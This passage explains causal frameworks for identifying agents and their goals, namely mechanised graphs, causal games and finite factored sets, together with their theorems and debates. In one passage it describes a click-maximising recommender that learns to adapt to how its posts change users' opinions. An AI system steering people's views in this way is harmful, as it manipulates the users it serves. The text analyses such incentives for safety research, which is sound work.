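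An agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism, but not to an intervention on the variable itself. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only between rounds. If the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left in every round, this intervenes on Ũ, and the mouse will learn to go left. If the experimenter lifts the mouse onto the left square in a single round after it has finished learning, this intervenes on X, and the mouse's decision rule doesn't change.

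### From interventions to a labelled graph

The first algorithm finds the arrows between variables, including mechanism variables. For each ordered pair, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, varies the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes under at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from the first to the second. These experiments also determine the direction of every arrow, which observation alone often cannot do.

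The algorithm then separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. It labels an arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms as terminal if

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter makes the children of W ignore W, and
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after the experimenter makes the children of V ignore V.

The first condition means that W matters apart from its effects, and the second means that V adapts because of its effects. The experimenter cuts off the children by changing their mechanisms, so that the agent can learn that they have been cut off. The experiments on the mouse give the following results.

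| Experiment | Mouse's decision rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Change q from 0.9 to 0.1 | changes from right to left | arrow Ũ → D̃ |
| Change p from 0.75 to 0.25 | changes from right to left | arrow X̃ → D̃ |
| Make the position a coin flip, then change q | stays the same | Ũ → D̃ is terminal |
| Give out cheese at random whatever the position, then change p | stays the same | X̃ → D̃ is not terminal |

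In each of the first two experiments, the chance of getting the cheese by going right falls from 0.70 to 0.30. In the third, both choices are equally good, so the mouse has no reason to switch. The arrow Ũ → D̃ also meets the other condition, because U has no children to cut off. The experimenter has to try several settings, because a mouse on ice with p = 0.5 would not respond to the cheese either.

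The second algorithm turns the labelled arrows into an influence diagram, which the paper calls a game graph because it may contain several agents. For every terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, it marks V as a decision and W as a utility, and it marks the rest as chance variables. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or in a chain. The mouse example has one terminal arrow, Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

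A third algorithm goes in the opposite direction, from a game graph to a mechanised graph. It draws an arrow Ṽ → D̃ if a dummy parent added to V would be d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and its observations. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and there is a directed path from D to V that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

### What the theorems guarantee

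Theorem 1 states that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph, given five assumptions:

- If one links each decision to the utilities of its own agent that it leads to, every connected group consists of exactly one agent's decisions and utilities, with at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks the same one.
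- Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof uses the last assumption to build a test for each decision. The experimenter takes a path from the decision to the utility and makes each variable after the decision copy the one before it, so that the best choice is 1. The experimenter then inverts the last step, so that the best choice is 0. The decision rule has to change in response, and this change reveals the arrow.

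Theorem 2 states that converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Theorem 3 states the same for the opposite round trip, but only for mechanised graphs that come from a game satisfying the assumptions and in which every mechanism that responds to another also has an incoming terminal arrow. Without this restriction, the conversion could lose information, because a game graph cannot represent that a chance variable's mechanism responds to something.

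Theorem 1 assumes that the system is a game with real decisions and utilities, and the fourth assumption rules out anything else that adapts as a decision does. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments recover decision and utility labels that already exist. This is a useful consistency check, but it can't establish that a given physical system has decisions or utilities.

The first assumption also excludes some cases that matter for alignment, such as assistance games, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer from the human's behaviour. Because the robot and the human have the same utility, the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent if the agent's choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study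 when several agents amount to one by asking whether one can view a group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

A problem with the recommender that Everitt and colleagues had redesigned to maximise predicted clicks became visible in mechanised graphs. Suppose the designers train the click predictor on past user data. If users reacted to posts differently, the data and therefore the predictions would change, and the system would learn a different policy. The mechanised graph represents this dependence as a path from the mechanism of the influenced opinion, through the mechanism of the utility, to the decision rule. The system therefore adapts to how its posts change people, even though the ordinary diagram permits no instrumental control incentive.

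Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, and his earlier co-authors probably had in mind a predictor that excludes the effect of changed opinions and so would have no such path. But the same influence diagram fits both predictors. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the graphical incentive criteria can be trusted only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. This is a substantial restriction, since designers often learn a system's objective from data about the people it affects.

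The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also questioned incentive analysis, using the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the best estimate. A plausible diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, which is clearly wrong. The algorithms find two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's estimates and the critic adapts to the actual rewards. The diagram's mistake was to treat only the critic as an agent. The existing incentive criteria apply to one agent, so they can't analyse the two-agent version, but a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as a single agent does give the expected incentives.

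### Causal games

Kenton and colleagues adapted their mechanised graphs from work that Hammond, Fox and colleagues published in 2023 as *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. The paper builds on Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each decision and utility belongs to one of several agents. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes an ordinary causal graph once every agent has a policy, so interventions have their usual meaning.

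Hammond and colleagues mechanise the game by adding a variable for each decision rule and one for the parameters of every other node. A rationality relation specifies which decision rules an agent might choose, given the other mechanisms. Under the best-response relation, for example, an agent may choose any rule that maximises its expected utility. They use a relation instead of a function because there may be several such rules. If each agent makes one decision, the game's Nash equilibria are the combinations of decision rules in which every rule is a best response to the rest.

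One example has a worker and a firm. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. The worker knows which type they are and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to hire. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

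Each side's best rule depends on the other's. If the firm hires only graduates, both types of worker should go to university, since they then get 4 or 3 instead of 0. If it hires everyone, neither should. If only hard workers go to university, the firm should hire only graduates. If workers decide by coin toss, education is uninformative and the firm should hire everyone, which gains 0.5 on average, whereas rejecting everyone loses 0.5. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows in both directions between the two decision rules, although the only arrow between the decisions runs from the worker's to the firm's.

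Because of this dependence, the effect of an intervention varies with who knows about it. Suppose that, in the equilibrium where all workers go to university and the firm hires only graduates, a lottery sends a random half of workers to university instead. If the firm doesn't know and keeps its rule, the average worker gets 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. If the firm knows before it chooses its rule, it hires everyone and the average worker gets 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call the lottery in the first case a post-policy intervention, which acts on the decision, and in the second case a pre-policy intervention, which acts on the decision rule.

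The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. When there are several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium that fits the question. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that the mechanisms always have a single solution. This game has one only if something determines which equilibrium the players reach.

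### Whether anyone can run the experiments

To apply the definition to a physical system, someone has to know which of its parts are mechanisms and be able to change them. Ryan Carey, an author of several of the influence diagram papers, doubted that there is a correct way to identify the mechanisms. Commenting on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), the forum post that presented the paper, he asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He thought such questions might have no objectively right answer, and the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

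Everitt replied that the division comes from repeated play. The paper's appendix illustrates this with an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If we leave the first-round choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the reward's mechanism to the second-round policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives the mechanised graph. Everitt thought the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers, because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He hoped to define "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

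The reply works for systems that face the same situation many times and learn only between rounds. Another reader of the *Discovering Agents* post pointed out that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, and that other agents can anticipate this. Ordinary variables would then influence mechanisms within a round, so the two kinds of intervention would no longer be clearly distinct. The same reader argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. This is partly consistent with the paper, which requires a definite procedure for measuring and setting every mechanism, but the method therefore cannot be applied to systems that lack one.

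Running time is another obstacle. Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, as does the number of pairs to test. But for each pair, the basic algorithm may also have to try every setting of the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings for each, even before adding mechanisms. Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce their number. He expected that this would seldom change whether the algorithms find an agent, though it can change how many they find. He had no results to support this. The paper also mentions faster discovery algorithms, which need extra assumptions.

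Everitt's broader answer was that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant, because the main value of the work is to clarify concepts such as agency and incentives. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, and the recommender example shows that thinking through an experiment can reveal a mistake without running it. But in a thought experiment the modeller has to supply the result, so the labels are only as reliable as the modeller's understanding of how the system would adapt.

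### How the labels depend on the variables

The labels also depend on which variables the graph includes, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. When the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead.

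They accept this and argue that the graphs don't contradict one another. When the blueprint is in the graph, the thermometer's mechanism is the process that turns blueprints into thermometers. When it isn't, the mechanism is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's choice. Each description is reasonable for somebody interested in those variables.

This is convincing for the thermometer, where every version of the graph contains an agent. But a bad choice of variables can also hide an agent. The algorithms can detect a decision only if the graph includes the agent's utility or a variable through which the decision affects it. If a modeller recorded the mouse's choices but neither its position nor the cheese, no experiment on those variables would reveal the mouse's goal. This error is worse for safety, because designers most need to find the goals they did not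 think to include.

The paper offers advice on choosing variables but no procedure. One rule is that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. The number of heads in two coin tosses can't be in the same graph as the tosses, because a total of two excludes tails on the first toss. Finite factored sets have no such rule, so the total can be a variable like any other.

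## Finite factored sets and the world as a product of independent factors

Causal graphs and influence diagrams both begin with a list of variables that someone has chosen. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that much of what people usually credit to the statistics comes from this list. Causal discovery infers the order of events from a joint distribution over particular variables, so its results depend on how someone has divided up the world as well as on the statistics. Those variables may be wrong even when the reasoning from them is correct, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. Garrabrant wants a reasoner to be able to question the choice of variables and compare different ways of dividing up the same situation.

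He illustrates the problem with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol has a random digit, 0 or 1, and an independently random colour, blue or green. The symbol is *bleen* if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and *grue* if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Anyone who knows a symbol's colour and whether it is grue or bleen can work out its digit, so a record of colour and "grueness" contains the same information as a record of colour and digit.

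The two records can still lead to different causal graphs. Suppose the symbol is blue with probability 0.6 and is a 0 with probability 0.7. A researcher who records colour and digit finds them independent and draws no arrow. A researcher who records colour and grueness finds that 70 per cent of blue symbols are bleen, but only 30 per cent of green symbols are. This researcher therefore looks for a causal link between colour and grueness.

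One remedy would be to include every definable variable. Four possible symbols already give 15 variables, counting the constant, and eight possibilities give 4,140. Most of these are exact functions of one another, and Garrabrant notes that Pearl's discovery methods cannot handle such variables without interventions. He therefore replaces the graph with a different kind of object.

### Partitions and factorizations

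Garrabrant starts with a finite set S, whose elements we can think of as possible worlds. A variable is a partition of S, which divides the set into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together cover it. Each part contains the worlds in which the variable has a particular value. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are the same variable by this definition, because they divide the worlds in the same way. If the parts of Y subdivide the parts of X, then X can be derived from Y.

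A factorization of S is a set of partitions of S, called factors, each with more than one part. If we choose one part from each factor, exactly one world lies in all the chosen parts, whichever parts we choose. A factorization therefore presents S as a product, whereas a partition presents it as a sum of separate pieces. A finite factored set is a finite set S together with one of its factorizations.

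The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. In terms of the example, 0 stands for a blue 0, 1 for a blue 1, 2 for a green 0 and 3 for a green 1.

| Factors | Meaning for the symbol |
|---|---|
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | the whole symbol as a single factor |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {0, 2}, {1, 3} | colour and digit |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {0, 3}, {1, 2} | colour and grueness |
| {0, 2}, {1, 3} and {0, 3}, {1, 2} | digit and grueness |

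In the second row, for example, the parts {0, 1} and {0, 2} share only the element 0, so "blue" and "digit 0" together identify one symbol.

The number of worlds is the product of the number of parts in each factor, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, which has a single factor. For other sizes, the number of factorizations grows quickly, from 61 for six elements to more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not contain these numbers, and added them in April 2021.

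A probability distribution on a factored set has to make the factors independent. The probability of a world s is then

P(s) = ∏ P(the part of b that contains s),

with the product running over all factors b. With the probabilities above, this excludes the third and fourth rows of the table, because grueness depends on both colour and digit. The first row fits any distribution, since a single factor has nothing to be independent of. The assumption that the world is a product of independent factors is therefore not restrictive in itself. It only becomes a substantive claim when there are at least two factors.

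The worlds in S may differ in ways that nobody observes. If we see only the total of two dice, there are eleven possible observations, and because eleven is prime, the set of totals has no useful factorization, although the set of 36 pairs of values does. Garrabrant therefore models a set of observations with a factored set and a function that maps each world to what an observer would see. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache et al., 2024) restates this in the language of random variables. The sample space Ω is a product Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, each coordinate is an independent background variable, and every other variable is a function of the coordinates.

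Finite factored sets require fewer prior choices than a causal graph, but someone still has to decide which observations count as different. This is a smaller commitment than choosing variables, because the model can include distinctions that are absent from the observations.

### History, structural independence and structural time

The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Suppose the factors are two coin tosses. The history of the first toss contains only that toss. The history of the number of heads contains both, because neither toss alone determines the number. A constant has an empty history.

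This definition requires that a smallest such set exist. Suppose two sets of factors, J and K, each determine X. If any two worlds s and t agree on the factors J and K share, we can build a third world that matches s on the factors in J and t on all the others. X has the same value in the third world as in s, because they agree on J, and the same value as in t, because they agree on K. X is therefore equal in s and t, so the shared factors are enough to determine it. Garrabrant calls the operation that builds such hybrid worlds a chimera function. It always produces a world, because every combination of factor values occurs in a factored set.

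Two variables are structurally independent, or "orthogonal" in the 2021 paper's terminology, if their histories have no factor in common. X comes before Y in structural time if H(X) is contained in H(Y), and strictly before if H(Y) also contains at least one other factor. The first toss comes strictly before the number of heads. The two tosses are structurally independent, and neither comes before the other. The number of heads and whether the tosses match have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other.

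In the colour-and-digit factorization, colour has a history of one factor and grueness has a history of two, so colour comes strictly before grueness. In the colour-and-grueness factorization, the digit instead has a history of two factors. The probabilities rule out the second factorization, and Garrabrant takes this as a formal reason to regard colour and digit as more basic than grueness. He suggests that being basic in this sense is part of what makes a concept useful.

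However, the argument depends on the probabilities. If the colour and the digit are both fair coin flips, all three pairs of variables are independent and all four factorizations fit. Garrabrant acknowledges that his framework has no reasonable way to treat this case, the uniform distribution on four worlds.

There are two arguments for calling the ordering "time". In one, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a process that reveals the background variables one after another. They argue that if X comes before Y, the process will always determine X no later than Y. This is right if "determine" means revealing the variable's whole history, but otherwise it can fail in a single run. For example, let Y be 1 if three coins all land heads and 0 otherwise, and let X be whether the first two match. X comes strictly before Y, but a tail on the first coin determines Y while X is still unknown.

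The other argument derives time from independence. X comes before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. If H(X) is contained in H(Y), any history disjoint from H(Y) is also disjoint from H(X). Conversely, if H(X) contains a factor that H(Y) lacks, that factor is itself a variable that is structurally independent of Y but not of X. Garrabrant considers this a natural interpretation of time that would make sense even outside his framework. Whether coming earlier in this sense has anything to do with causation is a separate question.

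In structural time, any derived variable also comes no later than the variables it is derived from. For example, the number of heads comes no later than the full record of the tosses, because anything that determines the record also determines the number.

### Conditional history and the rectangle requirement

To define conditional independence, we need the history of X given an event C. We can't define this as the smallest set of factors that determines X among the worlds in C. Suppose C is the event that two coins match. Each coin is determined by its own factor, so the two histories would be disjoint and the coins would count as independent given C, even though each coin determines the other when they match.

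In this case, there is no smallest set of factors that determines the first coin. Given that the coins match, {first} and {second} each determine it, but they have no factor in common, and the empty set does not determine it. The earlier proof fails here because a hybrid of heads-heads and tails-tails is heads-tails, which is not in C.

The definition therefore adds a requirement. A set of factors J counts only if C is a rectangle with respect to J:

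C = C_J × C_K,

where K contains all the other factors, C_J is the set of combinations of J's values that occur in C, and C_K is the same for K. In other words, every combination for J that occurs in C must occur there with every combination for K. Garrabrant and colleagues say that J "disintegrates" C when this holds. The conditional history H(X | C) is the smallest J that satisfies the requirement and fixes X within C.

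We can draw the four outcomes of the coins as a grid, with a row for each result of the first coin and a column for each result of the second. The matching outcomes, C, lie on the diagonal. C includes outcomes from both rows and both columns, so it would need all four outcomes to be a rectangle, but it has only two. Neither coin alone therefore meets the requirement. Given that the coins match, each coin's history contains both coins, so the coins are not structurally independent. By contrast, the event "the first coin is heads" fills one row of the grid, which is a rectangle. Given that event, the second coin's history is still just the second coin.

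Mayer explains why C should be a rectangle. Suppose a distribution gives every world positive probability, and the factors in J remain independent of the rest after we condition on C. Then every combination of values for J that occurs in C must occur there with every combination for the rest that occurs in C, so C is a rectangle. Conversely, if C is a rectangle, conditioning on it creates no dependence between J and the rest under any product distribution.

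X and Y are structurally independent given a variable Z if H(X | z) and H(Y | z) are disjoint for every value z. In the earlier collider example, where C is 1 when at least one of the bits A and B is 1, the event C=0 contains a single world, so the histories of A and B given C=0 are both empty. The event C=1 contains three of the four worlds and is not a rectangle, so both histories given C=1 contain both bits. A and B are therefore structurally dependent given C, as we would expect from the collider rule.

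Conditioning can also remove factors from a history, and which ones it removes may depend on the value conditioned on. Suppose two machines each make a part, and a coin decides who gets which. On heads Ann gets the first machine's part and Bob gets the second's, and on tails they swap. Without conditioning, the history of each person's part contains the coin and both machines. Given heads, the history of Ann's part contains only the first machine and the history of Bob's only the second, and given tails the reverse is true. Ann's part and Bob's part are therefore structurally independent given the coin.

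Suppose the first machine's parts are faulty 10 per cent of the time, the second's are faulty 50 per cent of the time, and the coin is fair. Each person then gets a faulty part with probability 0.3. Both parts are faulty with probability 0.05, but if they were independent, that probability would be 0.09. Once we know how the coin landed, the two parts are independent.

### The fundamental theorem

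A product distribution is one in which the factors are independent. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem states that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if

P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z)

for all values x, y and z in every product distribution. This is the usual definition of conditional independence, written without division so that it also makes sense when P(z) = 0. The theorem does for structural independence what the 1988 theorem did for d-separation.

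It is fairly easy to prove that structural independence implies probabilistic independence. Let J be the history of X given z, and let K be all the other factors, which include the history of Y given z. Let a₀ be the probability that the factors in J take values that occur in z, and a the probability that they take values that occur in z together with X=x. Define b₀ and b in the same way for K and Y=y. Since z is a rectangle and the factors are independent,

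P(x, z) = a b₀,  P(y, z) = a₀ b,  P(x, y, z) = a b,  P(z) = a₀ b₀.

Both sides of the equation in the theorem are then equal to a a₀ b b₀.

The converse is harder, and the 2021 proof turns it into a question about factoring polynomials. Garrabrant assigns an algebraic variable to each part of each factor. For two coins, these are h₁, t₁, h₂ and t₂. Each world becomes a product of variables, such as h₁t₂ for heads then tails, and each event becomes the sum of its worlds' products. Substituting probabilities for the variables gives the probability of the event.

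The polynomials factor as the events do. "The first coin is heads" becomes h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ = h₁(h₂ + t₂), a product of one polynomial for each coin. "The coins match" becomes h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which cannot be factored. In general, the polynomial for an event is a product of irreducible polynomials, one for each of the smallest groups of factors with respect to which the event is a rectangle.

Now write Q(z) for the polynomial of the event z, and suppose that X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution. Then

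Q(x, z) Q(y, z) − Q(x, y, z) Q(z)

is zero for all probabilities. It is also zero for all positive numbers, because we can rescale them into probabilities. A polynomial that vanishes on all positive numbers is the zero polynomial, so Q(z) must divide Q(x, z) Q(y, z).

The last step uses the fact that an irreducible polynomial, like a prime number, must divide at least one of two terms if it divides their product. Take an irreducible piece p of Q(z). If p failed to divide Q(x, z) for some x and Q(y, z) for some y, it would not divide their product. So p divides Q(x, z) for every x, or Q(y, z) for every y. In the first case, p's group of factors does not affect the value of X within z, so it lies outside X's history. In the second case, it lies outside Y's history. Therefore, no factor is in both histories.

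Independence fails in the matching coins example. The polynomial for "the first coin is heads and the coins match" is h₁h₂, and so is the polynomial for "the second coin is heads and the coins match". Their product, h₁²h₂², is not divisible by h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, the polynomial for "the coins match".

Garrabrant and colleagues give a different proof, which their co-author Matthias Mayer developed. It is based on which factors are relevant to an event. A factor is relevant to an event A given an event C if changing that factor's distribution, while keeping the others fixed, can change P(A | C). For two fair coins, the probability that the first is heads given that they match is 0.5. If we bias the second coin so that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, this probability rises to 0.9. The second coin is therefore relevant to the first landing heads, given that they match.

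Suppose A and B are independent given C in every product distribution. Let P and Q be two product distributions that differ in only one factor and give C positive probability. Their average is also a product distribution, so A and B are independent given C in all three. After some cancellation, this implies

[P(A | C) − Q(A | C)] × [P(B | C) − Q(B | C)] = 0.

A single change to one factor therefore can't affect the probabilities of both A and B.

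This still allows one change to a factor to affect A and a different change to the same factor to affect B. To rule this out, suppose some change affects A. All sufficiently similar changes also affect A, so none of them affects B. The effect on B is a polynomial along a path from these changes to any other change. This polynomial is zero at infinitely many points, so it is zero everywhere, and no change to the factor affects B.

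The rest of the proof, which is the longest part, shows that the relevant factors are exactly the ones in the history. In concrete terms, the definition of history, with its rectangle requirement, picks out the factors whose probabilities can make a difference.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an independence is structural if it holds throughout even one small open region of the product distributions, so one needn't check them all. As in Meek's theorem, the distributions where a non-structural independence holds take up no volume. One such independence is that of colour and grueness when the digit is fair.

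### Beyond finite sets

Both of these proofs assume finitely many worlds. Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the theorem would still hold if the factors could take infinitely many values, as long as the number of factors was finite. He also wanted to extend the theory to infinitely many factors, partly in the hope of describing continuous time, but he expected the theorem to fail in that case.

His counterexample amounts to an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with each toss as a factor. Let X be whether every toss is tails and Y whether every toss is heads. Both seem to depend on every toss, so they should not be structurally independent. But no product distribution gives both events positive probability. If "all heads" has positive probability, the later coins must be almost certain to land heads, so "all tails" has probability zero. An event of probability zero is independent of everything,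 so X and Y are independent in every product distribution.

Histories also become problematic. Let Z be whether the number of heads is finite. No single toss affects Z, so we can leave out any toss and still determine Z from the others. If we define the history of Z as the factors common to every set of factors that determines Z, that history is empty, and Z counts as independent of itself although it is not constant. Garrabrant thought this might be an advantage, because Kolmogorov's zero–one law implies that Z has probability 0 or 1 in every product distribution. He preferred to merge the infinitely many factors into finitely many before testing for independence.

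In 2025, Mayer proved a version of the theorem that allows any number of factors and any kind of values. It starts with a reference distribution and considers only the product distributions that give probability zero to the same events. The theorem states that X and Y are independent given Z in all these distributions if and only if their histories are disjoint, ignoring outcomes of total probability zero. This resolves the counterexample contrary to Garrabrant's intuition. Under any reference distribution, at least one of "all heads" and "all tails" has probability zero. The corresponding variable is effectively constant, so its history is empty and X and Y count as structurally independent.

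Continuous variables create a further difficulty because each exact value usually has probability zero, so one can't condition on the values one at a time. Mayer instead defines the history as a set of factors that varies with the outcome, and constructs it for almost all outcomes at once. Suppose a thermometer reading, instead of a coin, decides which machine serves Ann, and the first machine serves her below 20 degrees. Given the reading, Ann's history contains the first machine in outcomes below 20 degrees and the second machine in the rest, even though each exact reading has probability zero.

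An independence condition also replaces the rectangle requirement. The factors in the chosen set must be independent of the remaining factors given Z, and Mayer shows that checking this in the reference distribution is enough. This condition is equivalent to the rectangle requirement in the finite case, but an example in the paper shows that the two are not equivalent in general. The polynomial proof no longer works with infinitely many factors, but the proof through relevant factors still does, using sets of irrelevant factors that also vary with the outcome.

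Ignoring probability zero has odd consequences when there are uncountably many factors. Suppose there is one factor for every number between 0 and 1, and we form a set by using a random number to choose one factor. The set always contains a factor, but each particular factor has probability zero of being in it. Mayer counts such a set as empty, and the theorem requires this convention.

The finite theorem needs no reference distribution, because the uniform distribution gives every world positive probability. With infinitely many values, there may be no distribution that does this. Mayer leaves the version without a reference distribution to future work, so Mayer's theorem settles Garrabrant's conjecture only in a modified form.

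## The view that factored sets are causal models with deterministic nodes

Structural causal models and factored sets both start from independent background variables and make everything else an exact function of them. In a 2021 online discussion of Garrabrant's work, Paul Christiano argued that one can therefore see a factored set as a causal model whose noise variables are the factors and whose other variables may be fully deterministic.

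### Noise variables as factors

In Christiano's reading, a possible world is one setting of all the noise variables. The history of a node in an ordinary causal model is then the set of noise variables for that node and its ancestors, so being earlier in structural time means being upstream in the graph.

History and ancestry don't quite match if the functions are fixed. Suppose a radio's dial sets the station, a separate knob sets the volume, and the neighbours complain if the sound is loud. If the graph has a single node for the sound, covering both station and volume, then the dial is an ancestor of the complaint. But the dial is not in the complaint's history, because turning it never changes whether the neighbours complain. History seems the better guide to dependence here.

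The more important change is to allow nodes without noise of their own, such as the total of two dice. One could add such nodes to Pearl's framework too, and the two frameworks would then fit the same distributions. Christiano worried that Pearl's framework would then imply little, because a graph whose arrows all run from hidden noise to observed variables can reproduce any distribution. He thought such a graph was a fairly natural picture of the real world, but in it no observed variable causes another.

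D-separation also stops being a reliable test of conditional independence, as Christiano accepted after Garrabrant pointed it out. For example, let a, u and v be independent biased coins, recorded as 0 or 1. Let A equal a, let B be 1 when A and u differ, and let C be 1 when B and v differ. In the chain A → B → C, B d-separates A from C. If we instead draw A, B and C as direct functions of the coins, a has arrows into both A and C. The path through a avoids B, so B no longer d-separates A from C, although A and C are still independent given B.

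Both drawings give the same histories. Once we know B, the history of C contains only v and the history of A contains a and u. These histories have no factor in common, so A and C are structurally independent given B.

Christiano concluded that history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in these models, and he could think of no good alternative. He had not found it obvious in advance that the fundamental theorem would hold, and its truth made him more confident in the definition. He said he would reconsider if someone found a case where the definitions felt wrong, or a similarly compelling alternative.

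### Whether to keep the graph

Garrabrant uses a similar correspondence to motivate his 2021 paper. The factored set corresponds to the directed acyclic graph, structural time to directed paths, and structural independence to having no common ancestor. The rest of the paper departs from Pearl's framework and does not use graphs.

Christiano thought the theory would be easier to understand as two changes to Pearl's. The first replaces the directed acyclic graph with a bipartite graph, which has two groups of nodes and links only between the groups. Here the groups are presumably the noise variables and the variables that depend on them. The second change allows deterministic arrows. He thought the choice between starting from a set of worlds and starting from a list of variables was mostly a matter of taste.

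Garrabrant replied that a bipartite graph looks natural only in comparison with Pearl's approach, and that graphs stop being useful once one is working with factored sets. In a long introduction for researchers who infer causal structure from data, he might begin with graphs, but he would eventually drop them. He suspected that he and Christiano differed partly because he was interested in uses other than inferring time from statistics. Christiano agreed that bipartite graphs are natural only if one starts from Pearl. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about presentation.

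A recent theory shows what a bipartite graph can add. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, links each variable to the equations in which it appears. All other variables are functions of a set of outside inputs, which may be independent random variables. The main example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, after the water level has settled. The inputs are the inflow I, the drain area K and gravity g. The outflow O, the pressure P at the drain and the depth D satisfy

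O = I,  O = K√P,  P = gD.

Solving these gives P = I²/K² and D = I²/(K²g). If we treat the inputs as factors, the histories of O, P and D are {I}, {I, K} and {I, K, g}. Outflow therefore comes first in structural time, then pressure, then depth. Mooij derives the same causal order from the equations.

The theory also has a separation rule that accounts for determinism. The inflow determines the outflow, so outflow and pressure are independent given inflow. In a graph with an arrow from outflow to pressure, d-separation does not imply this independence, but the new rule does. However, the rule uses only which variables appear in which equations, so it doesn't reflect the fact that the outflow also determines the inflow. Conditional histories do, because they depend on the functions themselves.

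The equations, in turn, contain information about the effects of interventions, which the histories lack. Suppose we force the depth to a value d by replacing one of the equations with D = d. Replacing P = gD leaves the outflow equal to the inflow, whereas replacing O = I makes the outflow K√(gd). The histories of the original variables don't distinguish these two interventions. A modeller who needs to predict the effects of interventions therefore has a reason to keep the graph, even if Garrabrant's other purposes don't require one.

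### One factor for each row of a table

Garrabrant and colleagues gave a formal translation from causal graphs to factored spaces in 2024. It needs only the graph and the possible values of each node. Each node v gets one factor for every setting p of its parents, and that factor holds the value v would take if its parents had the values p. The sample space is the product of all these factors:

Ω = ∏ᵥ ∏ₚ (possible values of v)

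To find a node's value in a given world, we first find the values of its parents and then look up the matching factor.

Rohin Shah described the simplest case in a 2021 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*. Rain (A) causes a wet pavement (B), so the two are dependent and cannot both be factors. The factored set instead has three factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. Each factor is "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible worlds. Suppose the probabilities of "yes" are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2.

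| Rain? | Wet if rain? | Wet if no rain? | What we observe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rain, wet | 0.072 |
| yes | yes | no | rain, wet | 0.288 |
| yes | no | yes | rain, dry | 0.008 |
| yes | no | no | rain, dry | 0.032 |
| no | yes | yes | no rain, wet | 0.108 |
| no | no | yes | no rain, wet | 0.012 |
| no | yes | no | no rain, dry | 0.432 |
| no | no | no | no rain, dry | 0.048 |

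The eight worlds give only four different observations, because in each world one of the two "if" answers has no effect. The first two rows add up to 0.36, which is 0.4 × 0.9, as in the graph. The three free parameters, one for each factor, are the same three numbers that specify the graph's tables.

The history of A contains only the first factor. The history of B contains all three, since for each factor there is some world in which changing it changes whether the pavement is wet. A therefore comes strictly before B in structural time.

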